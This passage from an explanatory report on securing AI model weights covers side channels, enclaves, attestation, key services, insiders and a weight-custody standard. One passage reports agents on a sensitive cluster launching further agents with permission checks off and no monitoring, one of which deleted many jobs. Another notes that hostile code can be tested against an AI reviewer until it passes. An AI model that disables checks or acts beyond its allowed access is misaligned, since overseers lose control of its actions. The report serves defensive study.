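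Operators can also withhold the readings that attackers use. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that power and temperature data should be off for confidential computing and for GPUs divided among customers. Turning the data off removes some of the customers' monitoring but doesn't slow the model. Operators must block access to NVLink's traffic counters without relying on the tenant's software, because Zhang and colleagues found that cloud customers could install an older driver that still exposed the counters.

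Where sharing is unavoidable, a program can make its activity look the same whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues evened out the amount of server memory that the model's transfers touched, and their attacker could then do no better than guess. Doing this with dummy traffic uses bandwidth that real data may need. Inside an enclave, programmers can rewrite mathematical functions so that the data does not affect which code runs or which memory it uses. Cryptographic libraries already do this, though it makes the code slower and takes more programming effort. Intel leaves this work to the developers of SGX applications.

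Metal shielding blocks emissions that an antenna could pick up across a room, and it does not slow the model, but it helps much less against someone who can open the case and remove it. A chip can defend against that attacker by *shuffling* the order of its multiplications or *masking* its data with random numbers. Both slow inference. The simplest form of masking splits each value into two random-looking parts and computes on both, which at least doubles the arithmetic, so a service that needs 1,000 GPUs could need 2,000. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) explores adding side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs. Such protection makes most sense for devices in customers' hands. In a datacentre, locks and guards that keep out people with measuring equipment are likely to cost far less than a second set of GPUs.

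## What is known of deployed systems and whole datacentres

AI developers publish little about how they guard the machines that serve their models. Outsiders have to rely on press reports, the developers' own documents and the few incidents that became public.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

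Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This criticism is fair, because outside reviewers cannot test who can read the weights or how the key service behaves, so they may have missed good defences as well as bad mistakes. But Anthropic itself says in its risk reports that its defences are not meant to stop states, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies in general at roughly SL3.

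The rating gives almost no information about hardware. RAND first requires confidential computing at SL4, and a developer must meet all of a level's requirements to reach that level. A company could therefore be at SL3 with no enclaves, or with every GPU in an enclave if its staff had too much access.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen suggests isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. These measures are mostly not about chips either. They could slow the development of new models, which may explain why the companies have not gone further.

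### What the developers publish

Anthropic has described its defences in some detail. It uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and its strongest current models fall under the third, ASL-3. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic says that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers, but excludes three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- around ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
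- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can ask for temporary access

The last group probably includes many of the engineers who keep the service running.

Anthropic names ten notable controls, most of which govern people and their accounts. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls limit where data can go by capping outgoing bandwidth, dividing the network and blocking copies to storage outside the company's perimeter. None of the ten is an enclave or other hardware covered here. Anthropic may still use enclaves, since it chose which controls to list and redacted part of the text.

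Even the controls that Anthropic describes are hard to judge without figures. The company says its largest models take up several terabytes but does not publish its bandwidth cap. Copying 3 terabytes would take about three and a half days at 10 megabytes a second, and 59 years at the 1.6 kilobytes a second in RAND's example.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the scope and the ten controls are unchanged, and that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the controls without saying which. Anthropic also states that no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers it excludes.

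Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because attackers gain from better AI models faster than defenders do. It also expects that closing off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities, such as distillation, will make stealing the weights more attractive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier version names SL4 and recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This is advice to the industry, not a promise about Anthropic's own systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the launch of its planned "moonshot" research projects, which include work on security against the best-resourced attackers. Those projects might involve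 new hardware, but the announcement contains no information on this.

In 2024, OpenAI called on chipmakers and researchers to bring "trusted computing" to AI accelerators, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. This doesn't show what protections OpenAI uses now. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels as targets for models with dangerous abilities, not as ratings of its current defences.

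No leading developer has publicly said that it serves its weights inside an enclave. Google's description of Private AI Compute comes closest, but that system is meant to protect users' data and covers only part of what Gemini does. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference describes a design rather than a running system. OpenAI and Anthropic may well use enclaves for some models without disclosing it, to avoid informing attackers.

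### Incidents and the hardware that might have stopped them

The best-known leak of weights happened in early 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA models online within about a week of Meta releasing them to researchers who had applied for access. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed another leak, which it blamed on an employee of an early-access customer.

Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had given the recipients files they could copy. Memory safety and capabilities would have made no difference. An enclave would have helped only if the developer had sent encrypted files and released the key only to approved machines. The researchers who received Meta's weights wanted to study and modify them, so this restriction would have defeated much of the purpose of sharing them. The restriction would have suited Mistral's customer better, if that customer only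 needed to run the model.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. Protecting weights in memory does not protect employees' messages.

Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorized access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights.

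An enclave would have processed these contractors' requests, as it does for anyone with a valid key. Memory-safe hardware could have helped only if the flaw in the platform was a memory bug, which is unclear from the published accounts. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most about distillation. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts. With their access, the contractors could have collected that many in two weeks by having a program send one request every two minutes, but there is no report that they did.

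The incident most relevant to shared GPU servers is a critical vulnerability in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use a GPU. The security company Wiz disclosed it in July 2025, and no theft through it is known. A malicious container could take control of the machine it ran on, because a privileged part of the toolkit trusted settings that came from the container. On a server shared by several customers, the attacker could then reach the other customers' models.

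This was a logic error, so capabilities would not have stopped it. NVIDIA wrote much of the toolkit in Go, which is a memory-safe language. Whether an enclave would have helped depends on where its boundary lies. If each customer has a separate confidential virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the host still can't read the other customers' memory. But if a developer runs an untrusted container in the same virtual machine as the model, an attacker who breaks out of the container is already inside the enclave with the weights.

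AI agents can also cause incidents using access that people gave them. Anthropic reported that one employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and no monitoring covered them. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted many jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to check. An enclave could have kept these agents from reading weights only if the employee's account could not read them either.

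These few cases are a poor sample because they leave out any thief careful enough to avoid detection. But they fit the impression from RAND's list of attack vectors that many attacks rely on access somebody already has.

### One model on several makers' chips

In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic has said it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Using several suppliers gives it more capacity and bargaining power, but all the copies contain the same weights, so a thief can choose whichever is easiest to steal.

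Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 5% at the least protected of four services and 1% at each of the other three. If these chances are independent, the chance of theft from at least one service is about 7.8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.99³). Perfect protection at the three better services would reduce this only to 5%, while protecting the worst one as well as the others would reduce it to about 3.9%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer should start with the least protected service, even if a better-protected one is easier to improve.

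The advice to keep every copy of the weights in an enclave is hard to follow with a mixed fleet of chips. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode, but rented Trainium chips and the TPUs available before the 8tx have no publicly documented equivalent. A developer who follows the advice therefore has to give up much of its capacity or wait for new chips.

The developer could instead keep only its most valuable model off the weaker hardware. Anthropic already runs the versions it makes for US national security customers separately, in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Those customers pay for the isolation and accept the inconvenience, but the general public might not.

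### Attesting and updating thousands of GPUs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 confidential GPUs and 0.1% of them, or 10 GPUs, fail attestation on a given day for harmless reasons, such as old firmware or an expired certificate. In eight-GPU servers, those failures could block up to 10 servers, or 80 GPUs. In a system like NVIDIA's Rubin, where 72 GPUs form a single protected domain, they could block up to 10 racks, or 720 GPUs, which is over 7% of the fleet, unless the operator can run a rack without the faulty GPU. Larger protected domains encrypt more of the links, but they also let a single false alarm block many more GPUs.

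Operators will be tempted to accept machines with small discrepancies. They also have to choose between security and availability if the service that checks certificates goes offline. A key service that refuses every request until the checks resume is safe, but no server can restart in the meantime. If the key service releases keys without the checks, an attacker has a reason to knock the checking service offline. Keeping a recent copy of the revocation list is a reasonable compromise, though the copy may lack the newest entries.

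Updates create another period of weakness. To avoid an outage, an operator updates a few servers at a time. It stops sending new requests to them, lets them finish their current work, installs the update, restarts them, and has each one prove its new state and load the weights again. If each round covers 5% of the servers and lasts 45 minutes, updating the whole fleet takes 15 hours.

During those 15 hours the key service must accept both the old and the new version. Mixed hardware multiplies the number of approved combinations. Three kinds of chip, two firmware versions and two versions of the serving program already make 12. The staff who maintain the list of approved combinations must also remove the old entries promptly.

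Removing an old entry only prevents future starts. A machine that has already received the key has the weights in memory and doesn't need the key again. The developer can require each machine to prove its state at regular intervals and stop sending it requests if it fails, but losing requests won't deter an operator who wants to steal the weights.

### Debugging inside an enclave

When a serving program crashes on an ordinary server, engineers can inspect its memory to find the cause. In an enclave, that memory contains the weights and users' conversations in plaintext, so the isolation has to prevent engineers from reading it too. Debug mode would let them read it, but it also removes the protection. RAND's condition that the enclave output nothing except the model's answers would restrict even ordinary error logs.

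Anthropic reported that three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Two of them arose on TPU servers, so the same model behaved differently depending on where a request went. Anthropic said that its privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because engineers could not freely read the affected conversations. Those were ordinary access controls, and engineers would have seen even less with a strict enclave.

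An operator can reproduce many crashes on an unprotected machine with a public model or random weights, but not a fault that depends on the real weights or appears only under heavy load. A second enclave could collect encrypted memory dumps and run approved diagnostic tools on them. This keeps the weights protected, but the developer must also trust the tools' code.

### Keys and the people who approve code

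Every server needs the decryption key when it starts, so a large fleet depends on a key service that sends out the same secret many times a day. A developer can encrypt the copy at each datacentre with a different key. A stolen key then decrypts only one site's file and shows which site it leaked from, but that file still contains the whole model. For a model that spans two servers, the key service could also give each server only the key to its own half.

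Changing a key after a leak protects only new copies. Someone who has already taken the old file can still open it with the old key.

A thief may also store encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it years later. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes this as a worry after recent discoveries in cryptography. The threat is less serious for weights than for many other secrets, because newer models soon surpass old ones. But an old model with dangerous abilities would still have them when decrypted, without the safeguards its developer put around it.

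With administrators locked out, the most powerful insiders are those who can approve new serving code, because a few malicious lines in an approved release could leak the weights and still pass attestation.

The usual safeguard is to require several people to review and sign each release. Anthropic lists change management and two-party authorization among its ASL-3 measures, though its public description is unclear on whether two people must approve every change to the serving code. Frequent updates make careful review laborious. A team that releases twice a week needs 104 audits a year, and much of the code it changes most often to make the model faster reads the weights directly.

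AI systems now do some of this reviewing. Thezvi infers from the August risk report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. An AI reviewer can read every line of every release, which people rarely do, but an insider can test hostile code against a copy of the same reviewer until it passes. Requiring human signatures as well seems worth the delay for the small amount of code that runs inside an enclave.

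The companies take the threat from insiders seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

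### Contractors in the datacentre

According to Constantin, OpenAI divides its offices with turnstiles and screened-off areas, and Meta closes its Superintelligence Lab's building to most other staff. These measures protect conversations and laptops, but the weights of a deployed model are mostly in datacentres where other companies' technicians repair the machines.

Large fleets need a lot of repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory in 54 days, or about four a day. Some faults need only a restart, but others require a technician to open the server and replace parts. The interposer attacks on server memory also require someone to open the server once, for a short time.

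Guards at the gate will admit a technician who has a reason to be there. To protect against such a technician, an operator can send two people to every repair, film the work, and wipe the keys from a server before anyone opens it. After the repair, the operator can inspect the server and look for an unexpected device between the memory and the board before allowing the server to request keys again. Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six categories it plans for, but it does not describe in its ten notable controls how its cloud providers supervise repairs.

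### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's model in their own datacentre, for example to keep their data inside their country. The developer then has only a contract to stop them from copying the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to protect the model from the customer in this situation. An OPAQUE executive said that today's confidential AI instead "protects the customer from the model".

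*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which the developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet and sends the customer encrypted weights. As in NVIDIA's method of releasing keys, the machine gets the decryption key only if its attestation matches those conditions. The serving program first asks a key broker for a challenge, a random value that it can use only once. The hardware includes that value in the evidence it signs, so a customer cannot reuse evidence from an earlier start when the machine met the conditions. The standard's main addition to NVIDIA's method is a common format for the developer's conditions, which could help with fleets of mixed hardware if several chipmakers and cloud companies adopt it.

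OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the serving program as one ordinary process on one computer, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite test only the protocol's logic and skip the verification of GPU signatures. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol's rules, but a developer still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

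OPAQUE also acknowledges that the broker cannot distinguish a signature made by genuine hardware from one made with a key extracted from it. This limitation matters more here than in a cloud because the likely thief is the customer, who owns the server, controls its software and can open the case at leisure. TEE.fail and DDRop require only that level of access. On current Intel and AMD servers, the standard should stop a customer's employee from casually copying a file, as seems to have happened to Mistral, but it would not stop a customer who was prepared to attack the hardware.

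The developer can withdraw access if conditions change, but here too this stops only future starts unless the program has to renew permission regularly.

### What the missing data leave open

There are no public data on what share of leading models' weights is held in enclaves, or on how often a server fails attestation but still receives the decryption key. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can tell whether confidential computing has made theft less likely. A low number of known thefts could mean that the defences work, that few capable attackers have tried, or that some thefts went undetected.

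No one can compare the developers fairly either. Anthropic looks worse than a more secretive company partly because it publishes its mistakes, including the one involving agents on the sensitive cluster. The benchmarks give a good idea of how much an enclave slows one server, but there is no similar evidence on the overhead of attestation, debugging and updates across a whole fleet.

Developers could publish some of this without helping attackers, such as the percentage of servers that must pass attestation before they receive a key. They could share more sensitive details with reviewers who have internal access. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and letting reviewers examine the key service and the redacted caveats would answer the company's own objection to the December ratings.
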